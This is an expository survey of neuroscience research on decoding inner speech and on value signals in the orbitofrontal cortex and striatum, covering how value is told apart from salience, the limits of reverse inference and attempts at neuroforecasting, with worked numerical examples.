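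Freer thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about things like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. A person may be able to hide a thought by changing its form. When the first participant remembered the arrows as a picture instead of in words, the signal in her speech area became significantly weaker.

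Kunz and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first is to train a decoder on both attempted and inner speech, with every inner sentence labelled as silence. This is possible because average brain activity differs between attempted and inner speech along what the researchers call a "motor-intent" dimension, even in a man who could move only his eyes. In effect, the decoder learns to detect whether someone means to speak as well as what they would say. The researchers tested it only on recorded data, where it ignored inner speech and still decoded attempted speech well.

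The second safeguard, for people who want to communicate by inner speech, keeps the device locked until the user silently says a keyword. In a real-time test with one participant, the device correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time. Card and colleagues' system has a privacy mode in which it doesn't save the user's data. All these measures protect users from accidents, but they offer little protection from whoever controls the software, because that party could remove the lock or train a new decoder on the same signals.

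## Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex and striatum

An intention concerns one action, but a value bears on many choices, including some the chooser has never faced. If one drop of grape juice is worth three drops of apple juice to a monkey, an observer can predict that the monkey will choose two drops of grape over four of apple. Neuroscientists have found signals that track value in monkeys, rodents and people, but they still disagree about what the signals are for.

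### Inferring value from choices

The subjective value of an option is how much it is worth to the chooser. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from trade-offs. Suppose a monkey chooses many times between one drop of grape juice and a varying amount of apple juice. It almost never takes one drop of apple, but it takes two drops 11% of the time, three drops 50%, four drops 81% and six drops 98%. It is indifferent at three drops, so one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to the monkey.

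Researchers find the indifference point by fitting a curve to all the choices. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, use

$$P(\text{apple}) = \Phi\left(a_0 + a_1 \ln\frac{q_{\text{apple}}}{q_{\text{grape}}}\right), \qquad \rho = e^{-a_0/a_1}$$

Here $q$ is the amount of each juice, $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with $\Phi(0) = 0.5$, and $\rho$ is the ratio at which the animal is indifferent. The made-up monkey has $a_0 = -3.30$ and $a_1 = 3$, so $\rho = 3$. The steepness $a_1$ measures how consistently the monkey chooses. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ were both halved, $\rho$ would still be 3, but the monkey would take two drops of apple 27% of the time and four drops only 67% of the time. An experimenter who interferes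 with the brain can therefore distinguish a change in relative value, which moves the indifference point, from a loss of consistency, which flattens the curve.

If value rises in proportion to quantity, every offer can go on one scale. For example, if two drops of grape are worth six of apple, and one drop of apple is worth two of water, then one drop of grape should be worth six of water. The method fails for an animal that picks grape over apple, apple over water and water over grape, because no set of values fits such intransitive choices. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, points out that defining value this way is also circular, because the values are inferred from the choices they are supposed to explain. Finding the values in brain activity would avoid this circularity.

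### Neurons for what is offered and what is chosen

In 2006, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported apparent value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron from that study. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, whether or not the monkey chooses it. "Chosen value" cells track the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and "chosen juice" cells indicate only which juice it chose.

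When the monkey in the example takes two drops of grape over four of apple, an offer value cell for apple encodes 4, one for grape encodes 6, a chosen value cell encodes 6, and a chosen juice cell encodes "grape". If the grape offer is cut to one drop and the monkey switches to apple, the apple cell stays at 4, the grape cell falls to 3 and the chosen value cell to 4, and the chosen juice cell encodes "apple".

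These three variables explained the recordings better than alternatives such as the total value of the two offers. The cells' activity did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it, so they were probably not preparing a movement. In later experiments, orbitofrontal activity also reflected delay, probability and physical effort. In one, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the activity followed the rate at which they made that trade. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports matching groups of cells in mice, but the mouse cells also encoded where the options were.

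The same firing rate can stand for different values when the range of offers changes. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing of offer value cells rises in a straight line with value, but the slope shrinks as the range of values on offer grows. For a cell that can add at most 20 spikes per second, an increase of 10 spikes per second means 2 units of value if offers run from 0 to 4 units, but 5 units if they run from 0 to 10. An observer would have to know the range to read the value. Changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some other part of the decision circuit must correct for it.

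### Prices, brain scans and a common currency

To measure how much people value things, researchers use an auction that gives bidders a reason to be honest. A participant bids for a snack, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the snack at the drawn price, and otherwise she gets nothing. If the snack is worth $2 to her, her best bid is $2, because with a bid of $1 she would miss a good deal at $1.50, and with a bid of $3 she might have to pay $2.50.

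*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes brain scans taken during such auctions, in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, correlated with how much people would pay for food. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of this region tracked the value of money, trinkets and snacks alike. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* found that preferences across four categories of goods correlated with activity there and in the ventral striatum, the lower part of a structure deep in the brain. The correlation held when the researchers left out any one category.

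Bartra and colleagues pooled many such scanning studies in a 2013 meta-analysis. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, which takes its regions of interest from that work, reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum reliably rose with value, both for money and basic rewards such as food. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula correlated both positively and negatively with value, which may mean that these regions respond to how important an option is, whether good or bad. Human scans tend to place value signals closer to the midline than monkey recordings do, perhaps partly because the fMRI signal is weak in the central orbitofrontal cortex, where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded.

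According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain converts all options to a single scale so that it can compare a snack with a mug or with money. The overlap in the scans fits this idea but is far from proof, because one voxel contains so many neurons that separate populations for food and money could easily share it.

Value signals also appear in surprisingly many brain regions, including the primary visual cortex. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, doubt that all these regions do the same calculation. Some may use value to adjust another signal, such as attention to a target, and others may belong to separate decision systems. If there are separate systems, nobody knows what happens when they conflict.

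Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the idea of a universal scale. They imagine a university choosing between a researcher with a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and another with scores of 40 and 7. They argue that nothing determines whether 22 points of citations outweigh 3 points of teaching, so the university has to pick one criterion. But monkeys trade the type of juice against the amount quite consistently, so at least some choices seem to rely on a common scale.

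### Prediction errors in the striatum

The striatum's best-known value signal concerns surprise. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received, $r$, and the reward expected, $V$. In the simplest models of learning, a fraction $\alpha$ of the error updates the expectation:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\delta$$

Suppose an animal expects 4 drops of juice, receives 10, and has $\alpha = 0.5$. The error is +6, and the expectation rises to 7. Another 10 drops give an error of +3 and an expectation of 8.5. If no juice comes next, the error is −8.5. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reports that researchers have found such error signals in the midbrain neurons that release dopamine and, consistently, in the ventral striatum, where those neurons send their output.

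The brain computes errors about value, but it could do so without storing a value for every option, as Hayden and Niv (2021) explain in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. In a learning algorithm called the actor-critic, a "critic" keeps one expectation for the whole situation and uses it to compute prediction errors. An "actor" makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

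Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. If the learner starts by choosing at random, the critic's estimate settles around the average of 2.25 drops. The first two actions then produce prediction errors of −1.25 and −0.25, and the others produce +0.75. As the learner shifts to the better actions, the estimate rises towards 3. If the learner happens to choose one of the two best actions more often early on, it may end up always choosing that one. The actor's final weights could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which would make the fourth action look as worthless as the first. Prediction errors in the striatum are therefore compatible with a brain that never stores the values of individual actions. Some researchers also doubt, on statistical grounds, that the striatum contains neurons for such values.

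Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn this way. Participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and separately which of two others gave punishments less often. When they later chose between the option that rewarded less often and the one that punished less often, they tended to take the punishing one, which was worth less but had been the better choice in its own pair. Hayden and Niv argue that a brain that learned values would not make this mistake. But a brain that learned values relative to each pair could make it, so the experiment is mainly evidence against values on a fixed scale.

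### Value, task states or neither

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai defend a strong form of value theory, in which the primary function of the orbitofrontal cortex is to compute the identity and value of goods, even when the animal has no choice to make. According to the main rival, task-state theory, the region maps the situation the animal is in and what could follow from it. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, gives the example of a pedestrian at a kerb. Crossing leads to the far pavement with probability 0.6 and to hospital with probability 0.4, while waiting leads back to the kerb. Such a map can include the value of each outcome alongside the situations and the probabilities of moving between them.

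Barack describes an fMRI study by Schuck and colleagues that tested the map idea directly. Volunteers saw overlaid images of a face and a house and judged the age of one of them. They had to remember which category they were judging and what had come before. The medial orbitofrontal cortex carried information about all these facts, none of which was visible on the screen. Orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys also encode the current rule, and value theory doesn't obviously predict that. On the other hand, the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex seem to represent task states too. And when Baxter and colleagues trained monkeys to choose four times from one group of pictures and then once from another, with no cue to their place in the sequence, monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones.

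Hayden and Niv go further and argue that the brain may not routinely compute economic value. People can often choose by a shortcut, such as comparing flats on rent and looking at size only if the rents are equal. A system that uses shortcuts can still contain signals that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv compare it to a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout roughly checks only three or four. The scout's report correlates weakly with the site's value, and the swarm decides mainly through a race between sites to gain supporters. Anyone who recorded the scouts would find a value signal, although no bee computes the site's full value.

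They also suspect that some "value neurons" only respond to particular pictures or juices. If a neuron fires at an arbitrary rate for each of three options, two of the six possible orderings rise or fall steadily with value, so a third of such neurons would look like value neurons by chance. With four options, one in twelve would. This objection is weaker against Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, who varied the amount of each juice as well as its type.

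The two sides also interpret some of the same recordings differently. In 1999, Tremblay and Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons that responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv think these neurons encode preference, which they argue can't be what the brain compares because it must result from a comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the neurons encode value and have adapted to the range on offer. They point out that cells in their own task responded to apple juice the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Hayden and Niv accept that some studies found this stability, but say that most did not.

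### Stimulating and silencing the region

A correlation can't show that the brain uses a signal, so several groups have interfered with the signal itself. Shi describes stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys with a small electric current while they chose between juices. The current raises the firing of cells for both juices, but it should still bias choices when the juices' value ranges differ. This is because the cells adapt to the range of offers, so an extra spike should add more value when the range is wide. If apple offers span 10 units of value and grape offers span 4, and each cell has a range of 20 spikes, two extra spikes add 1 unit to apple and only 0.4 to grape, which should shift choices towards apple. Shi found a bias that depended on the ranges in this way, which is hard to explain as general disruption. When the monkeys saw the offers in sequence, a strong current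 during one offer pushed their choices towards the other.

Ballesta and colleagues then used even weaker currents of 5 to 15 microamps. Stimulation during the second offer flattened the choice curve without moving the indifference point, while stimulation during the first offer had no such effect. The monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing both, so the researchers concluded that the current disrupted the comparison but did not change the values. Error rates and response times did not change, so the animals had probably not lost interest.

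Silencing the region has given conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) had six rats choose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets, and used a light-sensitive protein to shut down the medial orbitofrontal cortex on half the trials. The average indifference ratio was 1.649 with the light off and 1.65 with it on. The experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth, and the choice curve was no flatter either. The light did disrupt another behaviour known to depend on the region, showing that the inactivation worked. The same group had already silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in the same task, also without effect.

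Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found the opposite. Their rats chose between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water, and larger images on a screen signalled larger rewards. Silencing the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex made the rats choose the larger reward less often, and their flavour preferences no longer matched their usual ones. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, or only the connection to it from the orbitofrontal cortex, also made the rats worse at choosing the larger reward but didn't change their flavour preferences. Even under silencing, the rats responded faster to larger rewards when only one reward was on offer, so they apparently still knew what the images were worth and had trouble only with choosing. In Kuwabara and colleagues' mice, silencing the lateral orbital area made relative values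 vary erratically.

Nobody has fully explained why the results differ. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, stress that animals don't need the region for simple choices when they have directly experienced the values. But Gore and colleagues' rats had also experienced their rewards. The groups silenced different parts of the region with different tools, and either difference could matter. Gardner and colleagues think several overlapping circuits can support economic choice, so an animal may manage without one of them.

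### Choices after brain damage

Healthy monkeys that have eaten their fill of a favourite food switch to objects that earn them a different food. Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex keep choosing the objects linked to the food they have just eaten. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as evidence that the region computes value. But Barack notes that these monkeys learn new links between objects and rewards as well as healthy ones do, and keep the links they learned before the damage. It is hard to see how they could do this if they had lost all their values.

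Value theorists reply that animals may use different values for choosing than for learning. Murray and colleagues found that when they inactivated the back of the central region before monkeys ate, the monkeys failed to switch afterwards. Inactivating the front had that effect only if they did it after the meal. This suggests that the back updates values and the front retrieves them. Task-state theorists can also accept that the region helps update values, since they treat value as part of the state.

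The human evidence is weaker than the famous cases suggest. One patient, known as EVR, could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating plans and management, and still not decide where to eat. Camille and colleagues found that patients with orbitofrontal damage made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage destroys the ability to compute or compare values. Messimeris and colleagues disagree. They reviewed group studies of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and report that the effects on consistency are small and don't appear in every study, and that patients still decide readily.

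Noise alone can make choices look intransitive. Suppose a person truly ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the better option only 80% of the time for those two pairs and 90% of the time for A against C. If they choose once from each pair, their choices will be circular 10% of the time. With accuracies of 95%, 95% and 99%, that falls to about 1%. Messimeris and colleagues cite evidence that patients' preferences are more variable than other people's but fundamentally transitive, which suggests that the damage makes their values less stable but doesn't destroy them.

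### What decoding leaves open

Researchers can decode value from the orbitofrontal cortex on single trials. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Rich and Wallis in which monkeys saw pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. Classifiers trained on orbitofrontal recordings identified the amount on offer more often than chance. All sides in the debate over the region's function can accept this result, because the classifiers could have detected a value on a common scale, a task state that includes the expected reward, or which picture the monkey was looking at. Barack still called that debate lively nearly twenty years after Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's paper.

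More accurate decoding would not end the debate, because researchers check the decoder against values inferred from choices, and anything else that influences choice will correlate with those values too. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", since there is no outside standard for calibrating value. They cite evidence that orbitofrontal activity changes when an experimenter alters people's preferences without changing the reward. To them, this suggests that the signal isn't economic value. A defender of value theory could reply that if the preference changed, the subjective value changed with it.

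Whether the neurons encode value on a common scale or encode the pictures themselves hardly matters for predicting choices between familiar pictures. It matters more for options that the animal has never seen together. To test this, Hayden and Niv propose showing two pictures in a new combination, each worth 0.1 ml of juice, and comparing the neurons' response with their response to a single picture worth 0.2 ml. The two responses should be similar if the neurons encode value on a common scale, but there is no reason to expect this if they encode the pictures themselves. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had run this test.

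## Telling value apart from salience, attention and arousal

A brain signal that rises with an option's value may instead be tracking salience, attention or arousal, if these rise with value too. Salience is how strongly a thing draws attention, whether it is good or bad. A $20 bill and a snake, two examples from Carnegie Mellon University, are both salient. Attention is the extra processing the brain gives to some things at the expense of others. Arousal is a general state of alertness, in which the heart beats faster and the pupils widen.

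In most experiments every option is good, so salience, attention and arousal all tend to rise with value. A hungry person looks sooner at a chocolate bar than at a cracker, gets ready to reach for it and feels more excited about it. John Maunsell warned in 2004 that an apparent reward signal might therefore be an attention signal, or the reverse. Leathers (2015), in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*, notes that activity correlates with value even in some muscles, which are not thought to make economic decisions.

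### Adding options that people dislike

Researchers can separate value from salience by including bad options. Suppose the options have whole-number values $v$ from −5 to +5, and that salience is the absolute value, $|v|$. Over the good options alone, value and salience are the same number, so they correlate perfectly. Over the whole range they don't correlate at all, because every good option has a bad counterpart that is equally salient:

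$$\sum_{v=-5}^{5} v\,|v| = 0$$

Including a few mildly bad options is not enough to separate value from salience. If the values run from −2 to +5, the correlation between the two is still 0.80.

The full range also shows whether a signal has the right shape. In this table, a "mixed" signal is the sum of value and salience, and a "good or bad" signal indicates only whether an option is good or bad, not by how much.

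| Signal | −5 | −1 | +1 | +5 | Correlation with value, −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −5 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Salience | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Good or bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

So a high correlation with value across the full range rules out pure salience, but it doesn't establish that the signal is value.

*Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making* (Litt, Plassmann and colleagues, 2011) applied this test to food. The researchers scanned 20 people while they looked at pictures of 60 foods. Most people like half of these foods, such as potato chips and candy bars, and dislike the other half, such as liverwurst and baby food. For each picture, participants had two seconds to answer "strong no", "no", "yes" or "strong yes" to eating the food after the experiment. The researchers later picked one trial at random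 and acted on the answer, so participants had a reason to be honest. They coded the value of the four answers as −2, −1, 1 and 2, and salience as 1 for "no" or "yes" and 2 for either strong answer.

Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and in two parts of the cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface, rose with value but not with salience. Activity in the posterior insula, in several areas involved in movement or vision, and in a different part of the cingulate rose with salience but not with value. Activity in the ventral striatum and an area of visual cortex rose with both.

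This is good evidence that the orbitofrontal signal is more than attention, though 20 people are too few to rule out a small effect of salience there. The test also assumes that hated foods are as salient as loved ones. If bad options were only half as salient as good options of the same strength, a pure salience signal would correlate with value at 0.55 over the range from −5 to +5. Litt and colleagues' data partly support the assumption, because activity in the salience regions did not differ significantly between "strong yes" and "strong no". But people said yes faster than they said no, so the two kinds of answer did differ in some way. The experiment also could not separate attention, arousal and preparation for movement.

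Metereau and Dreher (2014) reached the opposite conclusion about the same region. In *The medial orbitofrontal cortex encodes a general unsigned value signal during anticipation*, they reported a signal there for both good and bad events. An unsigned value is $|v|$, which is salience. Some of the disagreement may arise because their signal appeared while people were anticipating an event, whereas Litt and colleagues' volunteers were making a choice.

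Researchers can vary a smell's intensity separately from its pleasantness, since a strong smell can be pleasant or foul. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that did this. Activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, followed intensity, while activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed pleasantness. In a later study that added neutral smells, the amygdala responded more to strong smells than to weak ones only when the smells were pleasant or unpleasant, so its activity did not simply reflect intensity.

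### One region, two signals

The mixed result in the ventral striatum could mean that single neurons combine value and salience, or that each voxel contains neurons of both kinds. Recordings from rats support the second explanation. In an experiment by Bissonette and colleagues, an odour signalled whether a correct response would earn a large or a small reward, and whether a mistake would bring bitter quinine. The rats were faster and more accurate when they expected a large reward or risked quinine than when they expected only a small reward, so both prospects motivated them. Some neurons fired most for the large reward and least for the risk of quinine, as value neurons should, while others fired more for both than for the small reward alone.

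Dopamine neurons show a similar division. Some fire more for rewards and less for unpleasant puffs of air, while others fire more for both. In people, *Anatomical and functional organization of the human substantia nigra and its connections* found that one part of the substantia nigra, a dopamine-producing region, responded more to winning money than to losing it, while two neighbouring parts responded about equally to both.

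The meaning of a region's activity can also depend on the task. Bissonette and colleagues describe an experiment by Cooper and Knutson in which people saw a cue for a gain, a loss or neither, and then had to press a button while a target was on the screen. When the money depended on their performance, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose for both gain and loss cues. When the outcome was certain regardless of performance, activity was higher for gains than for losses. A decoder trained on the certain outcomes could therefore misclassify loss cues as gain cues in the performance task.

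### What parietal neurons signal

The most heated dispute is over the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), towards the back of the brain. Each neuron there responds to objects in one part of the visual field. When a monkey chooses between two targets by looking at one of them, the neurons that respond to each target fire more if that target is linked to a larger reward. Many researchers concluded that these neurons encode the value of each eye movement, and that competition between the neurons determines the monkey's choice.

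In 2012, Leathers and Carl Olson tested this by adding penalties. Two monkeys learned two sets of four pictures. In each set, the pictures stood for a large reward, a small reward, a large penalty and a small penalty. The rewards were water, and the penalty was having to stare at a flashing picture, for one or eight seconds for one monkey and less than half as long for the other. On each trial, two pictures from the same set appeared for half a second, one on the left and one on the right. After a delay of at least a second, the monkey chose by looking towards one of the two locations.

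The monkeys chose large rewards over small ones and avoided large penalties. But the LIP neurons fired more for large rewards and large penalties than for small ones, which is the pattern expected of neurons that track salience. Roesch and Olson had used similar logic in 2004 and found that orbitofrontal neurons followed value, while neurons in premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fired more for both large rewards and large penalties.

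William Newsome and colleagues replied in 2013 that the LIP neurons had not behaved normally during the delay, so Leathers and Olson might have recorded from the wrong population. Leathers and Olson answered that their claim concerned the period just after the pictures appeared. In that period the neurons did fire more for larger rewards, the behaviour that had led others to propose a value signal. They attributed the unusual delay activity to having removed the targets from the screen and not having centred them on each neuron's preferred location. Three neurons had all the delay activity the critics wanted, and these also fired more for large penalties.

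Three neurons is a small sample, but the reply still counts against the general claim. If monkeys can choose by value while LIP signals salience, they don't need a value signal in LIP to do so. LIP may still signal value in other tasks or at other times.

Leathers then tried removing salience instead of balancing it. Two pictures promised different rewards but looked so alike that the monkeys got only about 75% of trials right. A picture's reward can't easily draw attention to it if the picture is hard to recognise. In the first quarter of a second, LIP neurons no longer distinguished the better picture from the worse one, while amygdala neurons still did. However, the main comparison used trials on which the monkey chose one of these pictures. If the monkey mistook the worse picture for the better one, a neuron encoding the value the monkey expected would also have failed to distinguish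 them. Leathers acknowledges this possibility but thinks salience is the simpler explanation.

The amygdala neurons also passed the penalty test, firing more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties. The evidence on penalties is shakier, since the title of a 2014 conference abstract on the first monkey's data called the penalty signals "weak and inconsistent".

Human brain scans suggest that the parietal cortex may carry both value and salience signals. *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) analyzed patterns of brain activity recorded while people predicted good and bad outcomes without having to choose. Patterns in the upper part of the posterior parietal cortex encoded value, and those in the lower part encoded salience. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* also found value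 signals in the left posterior parietal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex after controlling for salience, calculated from each person's own ratings.

The 2014 study also found that orbitofrontal patterns for the value of good outcomes resembled those for the value of bad ones. This comparison can help separate value from salience. Suppose a decoder trained on good outcomes scores +5 above +1. When tested on bad outcomes, it should score −1 above −5 if it has learned value, but −5 above −1 if it has learned salience.

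### Other things that look like value

*The problem with value*, a 2014 review by John O'Doherty, lists further variables that researchers can mistake for value. One is the identity of the outcome, such as which juice is coming. Another is the outcome's effect on the body, such as a change in heart rate or muscle tension. A third is information about whether things went well. *Distinguishing informational from value-related encoding of rewarding and punishing outcomes* (2014) found signals in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior insula that indicated whether an outcome was a reward or a punishment, regardless of its size. This is the "good or bad" signal in the table. Researchers can tell it apart from value by comparing large rewards with small ones, but not by including bad options.

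Uncertainty can also be mistaken for value. *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand* reports recordings from 68 LIP neurons in monkeys that saw cues for a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of reward. The neurons fired more at 100% than at 0%, as they would if they encoded value. But their firing at 50% was above the midpoint between those two rates, so they were also responding to uncertainty about the reward.

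Salience has more than one definition when an option has both good and bad parts. Kahnt and Tobler, in *Salience signals in the right temporoparietal junction facilitate value-based decisions*, distinguish "global" salience, which adds the positive and negative values and then takes the absolute value of the sum, from "elemental" salience, which takes the absolute value of each before adding them. A prize worth +5 that comes with an electric shock worth −5 has a global salience of 0 and an elemental salience of 10. An experimenter who controls for one could easily fail to control for the other.

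The analysis can also create a false signal. Suppose a region responds with 1 to a shock and 0 to its absence, and that shocks follow a cue half the time. A common fMRI analysis first fits one average response to all the outcomes, here 0.5, and then checks whether the remainder matches the prediction error. The remainder is +0.5 after a shock and −0.5 after no shock. These are also the values of the salience version of the prediction error, which treats any shock as more than expected. Bissonette and colleagues warn that a region that merely reacts to shocks could therefore appear to compute prediction errors.

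### From an active region to a mental state

The experiments described so far set the value of an option and then measured brain activity. Mind reading requires inferring a mental state from the activity, as in "The striatum was active, so she was expecting a reward." Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack published an influential critique of it in 2006. The inference is weaker the more often the region is active when people are *not* expecting a reward.

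Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose a region is active in 80% of reward tasks and 40% of other tasks, and that before the scan a reward task was as likely as any other kind. Then

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.67$$

So the scan raises the probability from 50% to 67%. If only one task in ten involved reward, the same activity would raise the probability from 10% to only 18%. A region that was active in just 10% of other tasks would raise the probability from 50% to 89%. Reverse inference is therefore legitimate, but it is weak when the region responds to many things, as the ventral striatum does.

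A common reply is that a decoder can use the whole pattern of activity, which may be far more specific than any one region. For example, if region A carries the mixed signal from the table, $v + |v|$, and region B carries only salience, $|v|$, then neither gives the value of an option on its own, but subtracting B from A gives exactly $v$. Litt and colleagues found regions roughly like both, so a decoder could plausibly learn to subtract one from the other.

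But the decoder can learn this only if its training examples include bad options. If all the training options are good, A is always $2v$ and B is always $v$, so many combinations of the two fit perfectly. A standard method that penalizes large weights would choose $0.4A + 0.2B$, which gives the correct value for every good option. For an option worth −5, A is 0 and B is 5, so the decoder returns +1. It returns only +0.2 for an option worth −1, so it ranks the worse option higher. More voxels would not solve this if the training data still contained no bad options.

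The probabilities also depend on the training examples. Suppose a pattern decoder outputs "reward" in 80% of reward tasks and in only 5% of the other tasks its makers tried. If reward and the alternative were equally likely beforehand, an output of "reward" means a 94% chance of reward. But if its makers never tried threats, and the decoder also outputs "reward" for 60% of those, the chance is only 57% when the real alternative is a threat. Pattern decoders can be more specific than single regions, but only testing them on the likely alternatives can show whether they are.

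### What a value signal would have to do

A signal specific to value would have to rise with the size of a good outcome and fall with the size of a bad one. It would have to stay the same when an experimenter changed salience, effort or uncertainty without changing the option's value. It would also have to represent the same thing across tasks, which the signal in the nucleus accumbens did not do.

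The orbitofrontal cortex comes closest, because its signals have passed the test with good and bad outcomes in both monkeys and people, although Metereau and Dreher's result is an exception. The signals also change when the value of the same thing changes. Barack cites recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons responded less to an odour that predicted a juice after the animal had drunk as much of that juice as it wanted. This result alone is ambiguous, because a full animal is also less motivated and pays less attention. A stronger test would keep giving the juice until the animal disliked it, because the odour's value would keep falling while its salience started to rise again.

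## Forecasting what crowds will choose from a few brains

Neuroforecasting is the attempt to predict the choices of a large population from the brain activity of a few dozen people outside it. Much of this work uses fMRI and concentrates on the nucleus accumbens, even though activity there can mean different things in different tasks. A record company that wants to know which songs will sell can use a brain signal that correlates with sales without knowing whether the signal stands for value or for excitement.

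### Predicting one person's purchases

The work on crowds grew out of attempts to predict individuals. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) scanned 26 people while they shopped. Participants saw a product for four seconds, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it. They had $20 to spend in each session, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision for real.

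Accumbens activity was higher for products that people went on to buy, even before the price appeared. After the price appeared, activity before a purchase was higher in the medial prefrontal cortex and lower in the right insula. Button positions were random, as in the adding and subtracting experiment, so the activity could not reflect preparation to press a particular button. The researchers used activity in all three regions to predict purchases with 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

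People's ratings of the products and prices predicted their purchases far better than their brain activity did. The researchers compared models by pseudo-R², which is 0 when a model predicts no better than a baseline and rises as the fit improves. It was 0.105 for brain activity, 0.528 for the ratings, and 0.533 for both together. People gave the ratings after the scan, so their purchases may have influenced their answers. Even so, the scans added very little to what people could report about themselves.

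### Songs, films and videos

Berns and Moore (2011), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, reanalyzed scans from an experiment on how popularity affects teenagers' taste in music. The 27 participants had listened to 15-second clips by little-known musicians. Sales figures for the next three years were available for 87 of the songs. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated with the logarithm of sales at 0.32, or 0.27 without one outlier. The teenagers' average liking for a song correlated with sales at only 0.11, which was not significant.

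A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in log sales. When Berns and Moore counted any song that sold more than 15,000 copies as a hit, a model based on brain activity correctly identified 80% of the non-hits but only 30% of the hits. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Discover's *What makes a song commercially successful* notes that the sales figures included whole albums, and quotes the neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel: "I would not invest in a company based on this".

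Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, set out from the start to forecast which projects would be funded on Kickstarter, a website where a project receives money only if pledges reach a target. They scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to put money towards 36 documentary films, 18 of which had reached their targets weeks later. The participants' ratings predicted their own decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in selected brain regions. But brain activity was better at predicting which films would be funded on Kickstarter. It was 59.1% accurate, while the participants' ratings and choices together were 52.9% accurate, no better than chance. In a second study with 32 people and 36 projects, brain activity was 61.1% accurate, and ratings and choices were 55.8% accurate.

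Simple rules might match these forecasts. In the second study, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so always guessing failure would have been right 61.1% of the time. The researchers compared their accuracy with 50%, but they describe balancing the two outcomes only for individual choices. In the first study, 83% of projects pictured with a face succeeded, compared with 50% of those with text and 17% of those with a place. There were 12 of each kind, so predicting success for every face, failure for every place and guessing at random for the rest would get about 26 of 36 right, or 72%. However, this rule was chosen after seeing the results, and accumbens activity was still associated with success after the researchers controlled for the type of picture.

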